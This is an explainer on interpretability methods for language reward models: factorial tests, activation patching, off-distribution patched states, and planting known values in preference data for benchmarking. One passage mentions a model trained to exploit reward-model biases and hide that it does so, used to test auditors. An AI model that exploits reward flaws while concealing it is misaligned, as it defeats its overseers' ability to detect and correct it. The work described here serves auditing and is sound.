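- Noise makes the weights look more variable than they are. If the estimates for different prompt types have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each has a standard error of 0.3, the true standard deviation is about √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4.

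Chen, Zheng and Zhu found stable differences in how much weight people gave to length, and found that those who asked for shorter answers gave it less. But the estimates of individual weights were very noisy, because the median person had only six conversations. Information about the person improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of everyone's choices together improved them by 1.11. A reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the response cannot represent these personal differences unless the prompt reveals them.

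A third approach keeps the responses fixed and changes the prompt, which avoids much of the confounding. In the agreement example, a researcher could take the replies "Yes, that's right" and "No, that's wrong" and score both after many correct and incorrect claims. The difference between the two rewards is the effective weight of agreement for each claim. Changes in this weight across claims can't be due to the wording of the replies. Scoring the same replies after paraphrases of a claim shows how much of the variation is noise. The method suits short, general replies, since a detailed answer makes little sense after a different question.

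It is important to compare two responses under each prompt rather than score only one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, had six reward models select the best 30% from a pool of responses to many prompts. They then subtracted from each reward the model's average for other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. Reward levels can therefore differ a good deal between prompts, and if the reward of a single response changes with the prompt, the change may reflect only that difference.

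### People learn a feature before a combination

In all these cases the network stays the same and the feature weights change only with the prompt. Feature weights can also change through learning. Farashahi and Soltani (2021), in *Computational mechanisms of distributed value representations and mixed learning strategies*, studied how people learn the values of single features and of combinations, then trained artificial networks on the same task.

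The task used 27 coloured, patterned shapes, one for every combination of three shapes, three patterns and three colours. On each of 432 trials, a participant chose between two of them and learned which ones earned a reward. In one version, shape was the informative feature, with average reward probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Colour and pattern were almost useless separately but informative together. The average probabilities for their nine combinations were:

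| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Row 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Row 3 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

Every row and column averages about 0.5, so neither feature has a value of its own. The second difference for the first two columns of rows 1 and 3 is 0.63 − 0.27 − 0.37 + 0.74 = 0.73.

Farashahi and Soltani excluded 25 of their 92 students for performing too close to chance, then fitted 24 learning models to the choices of the other 67. The best model overall learned one value for the informative feature and one for the informative combination, and gradually forgot the values of options that the student had not chosen. It fitted 41 students best. A model with only single features fitted 21 better, and one that learned each of the 27 objects separately fitted the other five.

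At five points in the session, the participants also estimated the reward probability of each object. Farashahi and Soltani measured how strongly these estimates depended on the feature and on the combination, and fitted an exponential curve to each weight:

weight(t) = w_end − (w_end − w_start) e^(−t/τ)

The feature was clearly learned first, with a median time constant τ of 69 trials, compared with 985 for the combination. But 985 trials is more than twice the length of the session, so the curve for the combination extends far beyond the data. According to the formula, the combination's weight had moved only about 36% of the way to its final level by the last trial. The order of learning is therefore more certain than the exact ratio of the speeds.

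This order was not inevitable, because in simulations a learner that updates combinations in large steps can be more accurate early on than one that updates features in small steps. This can happen even though people see each feature value three times as often as each combination, which should make features faster to learn.

### How the recurrent networks learned the same task

Farashahi and Soltani then trained 50 recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another. Each had 120 recurrent units, four excitatory for every inhibitory one. Some connections were plastic, meaning that they kept changing in response to rewards. The researchers first used ordinary gradient training to teach the networks to learn reward probabilities in many random versions of the task. During the actual experiment, only the plastic connections changed. The networks also learned the feature first, with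 time constants of 80 and 201 trials.

Farashahi and Soltani used representational similarity analysis to find out which units represented which values. This method measures how differently a group of units responds to each pair of objects, and tests whether those differences match the differences in reward probability that each learning strategy predicts. Among units with plastic inputs, the inhibitory ones matched the values of the informative feature more closely, and the excitatory ones matched the values of whole objects. Both types represented the values of the feature combination about equally. These values were represented most strongly in units whose inputs were plastic but whose recurrent connections were not.

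The connections followed a similar division. Before the experiment, inputs for single features connected most strongly to inhibitory units, and inputs for whole objects to excitatory ones. As a network learned that a feature was valuable, the feature's connections to inhibitory units weakened and those to excitatory units strengthened. Both changes raised the activity of the excitatory units, the only units that drive the output. The combination showed only a trend towards stronger connections to excitatory units (P = 0.08).

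Cutting the connections from inhibitory to excitatory units with plastic inputs made the networks learn mainly object by object. Cutting the connections in the opposite direction left the mixed strategy largely intact.

Farashahi and Soltani conclude that plastic recurrent connections were crucial. They were crucial for reproducing the human pattern, including its order, but a network can learn the value of a combination without them. Most networks without them learned the task mainly object by object. However, a simpler network with no recurrent connections, only excitatory units and plastic inputs, learned both the feature and the combination. Unlike people, it learned them at about the same speed, with time constants of 37 and 50 trials.

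The networks also had an advantage over reward models because they received feature combinations as inputs and only had to learn their values. Of the 63 inputs, 9 stood for single features, 27 for pairs of features and 27 for whole objects. A reward model has to construct a feature such as "agrees with a user who is right" from the text before it can give it a weight.

### Reward models before and after retraining

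A reward model does not learn while it scores responses, because its parameters stay fixed. It receives no feedback on whether a score was correct, and scoring one response doesn't change the score of the next. The findings on plastic connections, disinhibition and lesions therefore do not describe how a reward model computes a value. Its effective feature weights can still differ between a prompt that asks for brevity and one that asks for detail, but only because the input is different.

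Reward models may also learn single features before combinations. If so, an early version might reward agreement by +0.6 for all users and only later learn to reward it by −0.6 for some and +1.8 for others. If training stopped too soon, the model's weights would be constant across users, although its human judges' weights are not. This is a hypothesis, since neither the human participants nor the networks learned from preference pairs. A developer could test it by saving the model at regular intervals and running the same factorial test on each copy. Rewards often change in scale during training, so the ratio of the second difference to the single-feature values is more informative than the size of the second difference alone.

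Developers also retrain reward models on new data, and values measured in the old version may not apply to the new one. If only the head changes, the step δ that each feature adds to the final state stays the same, and the feature's new value is w_new · δ. If the layers below change too, the researcher has to measure the steps again.

In a test with 1.7-billion-parameter models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that even two training runs with the same configuration ordered 15–19% of the response pairs within a prompt differently. They did not examine which features caused the differences, but a value found in one run needs to be confirmed in another before it is attributed to the training data.

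Retraining a reward model to reduce a bias can overcorrect it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) compared its own retraining method with a baseline that corrected only for length. With the baseline, the model was more accurate on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, than on its easy ones, where style favours the correct answer. Its general accuracy on RewardBench 2 also fell much further than with the paper's method. This was a single run, but the result resembles what happened when *SteerRM* took latents chosen for Skywork and removed them from the Tulu model.

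Some systems change the weights on purpose while a chatbot is training. *Focal Reward* (2026) scores answers against a list of criteria and has GPT-4o assign the criteria weights that add up to 1 for each question. The static version keeps these weights fixed throughout training, while the main method starts with them and keeps adjusting them. In the main method, a criterion's weight therefore depends on both the question and the stage of training, so a researcher has to record both.

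### Reward models that write before they score

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output only a number, from generative ones, which write a critique, and semi-scalar ones, which do both. A generative model is often an ordinary language model that writes its assessment and then a score, with no reward head and so no fixed w_r to project onto. Nadaf's library excludes models with truly non-linear heads because they also lack a fixed w_r.

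A researcher can still define a reward for such a model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the expected rating digit for open models, and the average of ten sampled ratings for two commercial ones. If P_k is the probability of digit k and u_k is the output layer's vector for that digit, the expected rating is r = Σ_k k P_k. Considering only the digit tokens, its gradient with respect to the final state is

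Σ_k P_k (k − r) u_k

This gradient takes the place of w_r, but it depends on the probabilities, so it differs between responses. If only the digits 1 and 5 are possible, the gradient is 4P(1 − P)(u₅ − u₁), where P is the probability of a 5. Its direction is constant, but it is almost three times as long at P = 0.5 as at P = 0.9. With more than two digits, its direction can also change. When a judge instead answers only "A" or "B", the log-odds of its answer are linear in the final state, and the difference between the two output vectors works like an ordinary reward direction.

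The critique creates a larger problem, because a feature can affect the score by changing what the model writes. Suppose a response that agrees with the user gets an average rating of 4.2, and one that disagrees gets 3.0. If the researcher shows the model the agreeing response but inserts the critique it wrote for the disagreeing one, the rating might be 3.3. Agreement then adds 1.2 to the rating in total, of which 0.3 is direct and 0.9 comes through the critique. An analysis of the final state with the critique held fixed would find only the 0.3.

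Sampling also adds noise. If the ratings of one response have a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.32, and a second difference of four such averages has a standard error of 0.63, so a conjunctive value of 1 would be hard to detect on a single prompt.

When a generative model compares two responses directly, a feature's weight may depend on the rival response too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* notes that which qualities matter, and how much, becomes clear only once the prompt and both responses are known. For example, a judge might consider length only when both answers are correct. In that case, no single score per response can reproduce all the judge's preferences. A factorial test is still possible because it needs only the judge's output, but the researcher has to use the same rival response in all four cases and repeat the test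 with other rivals.

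## Checking a located value by intervention

Activation patching directly tests whether the reward depends on a component identified by attribution. A researcher replaces that component's output, runs the rest of the network again and measures the change in reward. Attribution cannot show this dependence because it leaves the network's computation unchanged.

### Swapping outputs between two responses

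A preference pair supplies both of the runs that patching needs. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the preferred response but gives one component the output it had on the rejected response. Denoising inserts an output from the preferred response into the run on the rejected one. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), noising tests whether an output is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

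| Test | Response being run | Inserted output | A large change suggests that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Preferred | From the rejected response | the preference needs this output |
| Denoising | Rejected | From the preferred response | this output alone can raise the reward |
| Zero ablation | Preferred | Zeros | the reward needs something the component writes |

Noising and denoising can give different estimates of the same component's effect. Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 3 and the rejected one −1. Noising the component might lower the 3 to 2, a quarter of the gap, while denoising it might raise the −1 to 2, three quarters of the gap.

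Zero ablation removes the component's entire output, including the part that is the same for both responses. If a component adds 5 to the preferred response's reward and 4 to the rejected one's, and nothing else reacts, zero ablation has an effect of 5 and noising an effect of 1. Some researchers insert the component's average output instead of zeros. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both choices take the model too far from activations it could actually produce.

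Denoising tends to favour late components. A late component's output reflects everything that earlier components computed for the preferred response, so inserting it can restore the reward even if an earlier component computed the information the reward depends on. In the extreme case, inserting the whole final state restores the reward completely but doesn't show which component was responsible.

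Patching can only find components whose outputs differ between the two runs. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so swapping outputs between them cannot test a component that represents only whether the user is right. That test needs a second prompt, in which the user is wrong. In the agreement example, agreeing with a user who is right gets a reward of 2.0 and disagreeing gets 0.2, a gap of +1.8. The researcher runs both responses with the original prompt and, in each run, replaces the suspected component's output with its output from the second prompt. If the component supplies all the information about the user's correctness, the gap should change to −0.6, its value when the user is wrong. Measuring the gap cancels any shift in reward that depends only on the prompt.

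### Two components that can replace each other

Removing one component at a time can miss a value that two components both supply. Suppose attention heads P and Q each detect that a response is correct and write 2 along the reward direction. A later MLP cancels any excess over 2 by writing −max(0, P + Q − 2). For an incorrect response, all three write 0.

| | Head P | Head Q | Later MLP | Reward |
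|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| P removed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Q removed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each head has an attribution of 2, as large as the entire reward. Removing either head alone doesn't change the reward, because the MLP stops subtracting. Removing both lowers the reward from 2 to 0.

Denoising finds both heads without testing them together, because inserting either head's output into the run on the incorrect response raises the reward from 0 to 2. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate. A neuron that is active only when the response agrees and the user is right works like an AND gate. Noising has the advantage there, because noising either input removes the bonus, while denoising one input alone has no effect.

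*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines two scores for a set of components. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the researcher replaces the outputs of the set. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the researcher replaces all outputs outside the set. With the incorrect response as the source of the replacements, the example gives:

| Set | Necessity | Sufficiency |
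|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 |
| P and Q | 1 | 2 |
| P, Q and the later MLP | 1 | 1 |

The second set has a sufficiency of 2 because it omits the MLP that subtracts. Researchers could claim a sufficiency score of at least 1 whether they found only one head or both, so a high score does not prove that the description is complete. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such negative components an unsolved problem for judging circuits.

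Language models do compensate for missing components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is knocked out, another increases its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70% of the original effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also compensate when a single attention head is removed, but that the compensation is noisy, incomplete and different from head to head. In one mechanism, a small set of neurons normally erases part of what earlier components write, much like the MLP in the example.

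Testing every pair of components is slow. Nadaf reports about 30 minutes for 64 single patches on an 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, testing all 2,016 component pairs would take about 16 hours for one preference pair. A faster search, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) credits to Gong and colleagues, removes the main components first and then looks for others whose removal now has a larger effect than before.

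### The comparison in reward-lens

Nadaf tested whether attribution predicts the effect of patching. For the first preference pair in each of three subjects, he noised all 64 attention and MLP blocks one at a time. He then calculated the rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the absolute patching effects.

| Pair about | Skywork correlation | Skywork p-value | ArmoRM correlation | ArmoRM p-value |
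|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |

The mean correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Four of the six correlations are negative, and three have p-values below 0.05, although the caption of Nadaf's table gives these counts as three and two.

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, but Nadaf describes their patching effects as near zero. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09). On the correctness pair, attention blocks in layers 11, 9 and 14 had the largest effects, between 13.03 and 15.75.

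These results are good evidence that attribution can fail to predict patching, but not that the two are generally opposed, because each correlation and its p-value apply to only one pair. The size of the correlation also depends on the statistic used. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation was +0.42 (p = 0.0005), while the rank correlation was only +0.125.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a different agreement test, which correlates each component's attribution with its intervention effect across many inputs. A late MLP could do well on this test if its attribution is largest on the pairs where intervening on it has the largest effect, even though attribution ranks the 64 blocks badly within each pair.

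### Redundancy and other explanations

Patching and attribution are bound to disagree somewhat, because only patching includes a component's influence on later components. Nadaf also explains the disagreement by redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate for a change in a late MLP, but nothing downstream can compensate for a change in the early layers.

Redundancy cannot explain a near-zero effect at the last MLP, because no later block can compensate. If the patch replaced this MLP's output at the last token, the reward would change by the difference between the two responses' attributions, apart from the effect of the normalisation. Later blocks could compensate for the MLPs just before it, but they would have to do so almost completely to explain a near-zero effect. If they compensated for 70% of the change, as found in language models, 0.57 of the 1.90 attributed to the second-to-last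 MLP would remain.

The library's token alignment may explain the small late effects. Attribution uses only the last token, but patching replaces outputs from the first token up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer than the rejected one, its last token keeps its original output. A patch at the last MLP then has no effect, since no later attention block can carry the change to the last token. If the preferred response is shorter, its last token receives an output from partway through the rejected response. Nadaf does not give the lengths of the patched pairs.

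Another possible explanation for the large early effects is that patching pushed the model into states it never normally enters. A patched run usually gives a result between those of the two unpatched runs, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, so noising should normally change the reward by no more than the gap between them. The first MLP's effect of 30.31 is 4.7 times the mean reward gap of 6.4 for helpfulness pairs. Swapping the first MLP's output combines the embedding of one word with an output computed for whatever word occupies the same position in the other response. The later layers never received such combinations in training, so what they compute from them may have little to do with the preference.

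An effect larger than the gap does not prove this, because the 6.4 is an average over 200 pairs and the patched pair may have had a larger gap. Opposing contributions can also produce one. If one component adds 20 to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses and the others together subtract 14, the gap is 6, but swapping that one component changes the reward by 20. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites a study of 18 language models in which contributions against the predicted token were typically several times as large as those in favour.

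Three further experiments could separate these explanations, more than one of which may be correct:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Late MLPs are redundant | Replacing several of them together changes the reward by much more than the sum of their separate effects |
| The patch misses the last token | Patching only the last token gives the last MLP an effect close to the difference in its attributions |
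| Early patches create unnatural states | Inserting early outputs from an equally good response also changes the reward by a large amount |

The last experiment is a useful control in any patching study. If swapping activations between two equally good responses changes the reward as much as swapping them between a good response and a bad one, the effect comes from disrupting the model.

### States that the model never enters

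Patching can produce a state that the model would never produce on its own, even when both parts come from states that it does produce. Suppose a model's states are never more than 1 from the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin.

This example follows a proof by Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They show that, among convex sets of states, only a box aligned with the axes avoids the problem for every possible swap. They also found that three common interventions on language models moved the states away from their natural distribution: adding an average difference, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace.

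Such a shift is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the later layers, such as those at right angles to the reward direction in the head's input state. It is harmful when it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit showing how this can happen. The circuit adds up three units to get a score, and a positive score indicates class A. The last two rows show the two class B states after adding the average difference between the classes.

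| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works in both cases, but in the first case the whole score comes from unit 3, which no natural state activates. The intervention's success therefore doesn't show that the average difference represents class A.

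Grant and colleagues report that moving the patched state back to the nearest mixture of natural class A states removes the effect, which they take as confirmation. The test is less decisive than it seems, because that mixture is the midpoint of the two natural class A states, where the circuit's score is also 0. The correction therefore also removes the second patched state's score, even though that score came from a unit that class A normally uses.

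Nadaf's library includes a check for unnatural activations based on this work. It records a component's outputs on ordinary responses, calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far an inserted output a lies from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which in one dimension is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The library flags an output if D is above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the patch's effect is below 10% of the original reward gap, and pernicious otherwise. Nadaf reports no distances for the patches in his comparison.

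The default cut-off of 2 looks far too low for a large model. If an output has d entries and follows a Gaussian distribution, D² averages d, so a typical distance for 4,096 entries is about 64. Unless the code rescales the distance, the default would flag nearly every natural output. A researcher can set a better cut-off by measuring D for new ordinary responses and using, for example, the 99th percentile.

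Even with a good cut-off, checking the inserted output alone is the wrong test for a swap. That output comes from a normal run on another response, so it is natural by itself, like each entry of (1, 1). Only its combination with the rest of the residual stream is unusual. The researcher should therefore measure the distance of the whole state after the patch, and of the states in later layers.

Grant and colleagues describe a way to test whether a patched state's shift away from natural states matters. The researcher fits a flat surface through the natural states closest to the patched one and finds the part of the patched state that lies off this surface. The researcher then adds that part to many other natural states and checks whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the shift is probably harmless. The procedure can miss changes that appear only in untested contexts, and Grant and colleagues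 acknowledge that they have no method for identifying harmful shifts for every kind of claim.

Varying the strength of the intervention can provide further evidence. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* measures how effects vary with the size of the replacement. A researcher could similarly move a component's output a quarter, half and three quarters of the way towards its replacement. If nearly all of the effect appears only after the model's internal state has left its natural range, the effect is little evidence of how the model normally computes the reward.

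### Learned rewards with a known answer

An intervention can look convincing and still support the wrong account, so researchers also need cases where they know the answer. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used such cases by training networks to predict the rewards of simple games, where the true reward is a short piece of code. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions.

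In one game, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid and earns 1 for covering a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. The game's code finds the goal in the image before the move and checks whether the agent covers it in the image after the move. The reward network received both images, but the gradient of its reward showed that it was sensitive mainly to the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This rule works in the original game because the agent hides the goal by covering it.

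They tested the guess with images the game would never produce. When an image had no goal, the network gave a reward close to 1 instead of 0. When the agent covered one of two goals, the reward was close to 0 instead of 1. When there were many goals, the reward was negative.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the predicted reward depended most on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. Hiding the display made the predictions much noisier. In Breakout, where the display updates one step too late to help, the network relied mostly on the ball's position, and hiding the display made no difference.

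A wrong rule did not always lead to bad behaviour. In a version of the grid with two goals, an agent trained on the learned reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. In Seaquest without the display, training on the learned reward still gave a return of 540, compared with 934 for the true reward. An intervention that changes the reward therefore does not by itself show that a policy trained on the changed reward would behave differently.

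Michaud et al. used gradients to form hypotheses and constructed inputs to test them. He et al. did something similar for language reward models, and also used the biases they found to build data for retraining. The grid example shows that even in a test with a known answer, the network may have learned a different rule from the one that produced the training labels.

### Planting values in preference data

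A developer can create a known answer for a language reward model by planting values in its training data. The following recipe plants one feature value and one conjunctive value:

1. Choose four short, neutral phrases, F, G, H and K, and remove them from the ordinary training data. F will be worth 1.0. G and H will be worth nothing separately and 1.5 together. K is a decoy worth nothing.
2. Make two copies of a response and add a random selection of the phrases to each. Calculate 1.0F + 1.5GH for both copies, and draw the preferred one with the Bradley–Terry probability. A copy with only F should beat one with no phrases 73% of the time, a copy with G and H should win 82% of the time, and a copy with only G should win half the time.
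3. Mix many such pairs with ordinary preference pairs and train the reward model. Train a control model on the same texts, but choose the preferred copy in the planted pairs by tossing a coin.
4. Run a factorial test on new prompts to find out what each model learned. Add other phrases of the same length as well, in case the model rewards the extra words.
5. Apply each method without telling its users which phrases carry value, and compare its results with those of the factorial test.

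The number of pairs limits how precisely the data define the values. With 1,000 comparisons between copies with and without F, the standard error of F's value is about 0.07. With 1,000 comparisons each of neither phrase against G alone, H alone and both, the standard error of the conjunctive value is about 0.12. If the trained model's own values are 0.9 and 1.3, methods should be scored against these values, because a method that reports 0.9 for F has described the model correctly.

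Suppose the model learned the planted values exactly. A linear probe for G, built from responses half of which contain H, would give G a value of 0.75, the average of 0 and 1.5. The probe for H would also give 0.75. The sum of these values is correct for a response with both phrases, but a method passes the test only if it reports about 0 for each phrase alone and 1.5 for the combination. It should also give K a value near 0.

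Planting a value in the data does not determine where the network computes it. To create a known location, the developer can finish ordinary training, freeze everything except one MLP block, and train that block on the planted pairs. Restoring the block's old weights then removes everything the model learned from those pairs. A method for finding what changed should identify this block. It may also identify earlier components that detect the phrases and later ones that pass the value on, which is not necessarily a mistake. The developer can use patching to measure how much of the planted value each identified component carries.

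Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no benchmark that plants both kinds of value in a reward model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several benchmarks for language models, including MIB, which tests methods for finding circuits and variables, and RAVEL, which tests whether methods can isolate a concept by swapping activations.

Other researchers have planted biases in models that write responses. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Anthropic trained to exploit fictional biases of reward models and to hide that it does so. The planted biases are known, but they are in a chatbot's behaviour, and the paper tests whether an auditor can detect them.

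In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to recover biases planted in models for clinical use, with and without three tools that work on the model's internals. All three tools helped with biases about race, but steering, which changes the model's internal states, reduced recovery of biases about age by 0.21. A benchmark for reward models should include many different features, since success with one planted value may not carry over to another.

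### A checklist for location claims

These questions apply to any published claim that a component or direction produces a value in a reward model:

1. Do the two responses differ only in the feature, and does the patch cover the tokens where the difference matters?
2. Did the researchers patch in both directions and look for backups by removing several components together?
3. Is the effect larger than that of random sets of components of the same size, and larger than the effect of swapping between equally good responses?
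4. Does the patched state, including the part that the researchers did not replace, stay within the range of natural states? An effect several times the original reward gap calls for an explanation.
5. How much does the same patch change the values of other features?
6. For a combination, does the patch remove the second difference, or does it only lower the reward of responses with both features?
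7. Does the result hold for new prompts and paraphrases, with an uncertainty estimate based on many pairs?
8. Has the method recovered a planted value of the same kind in a similar model?
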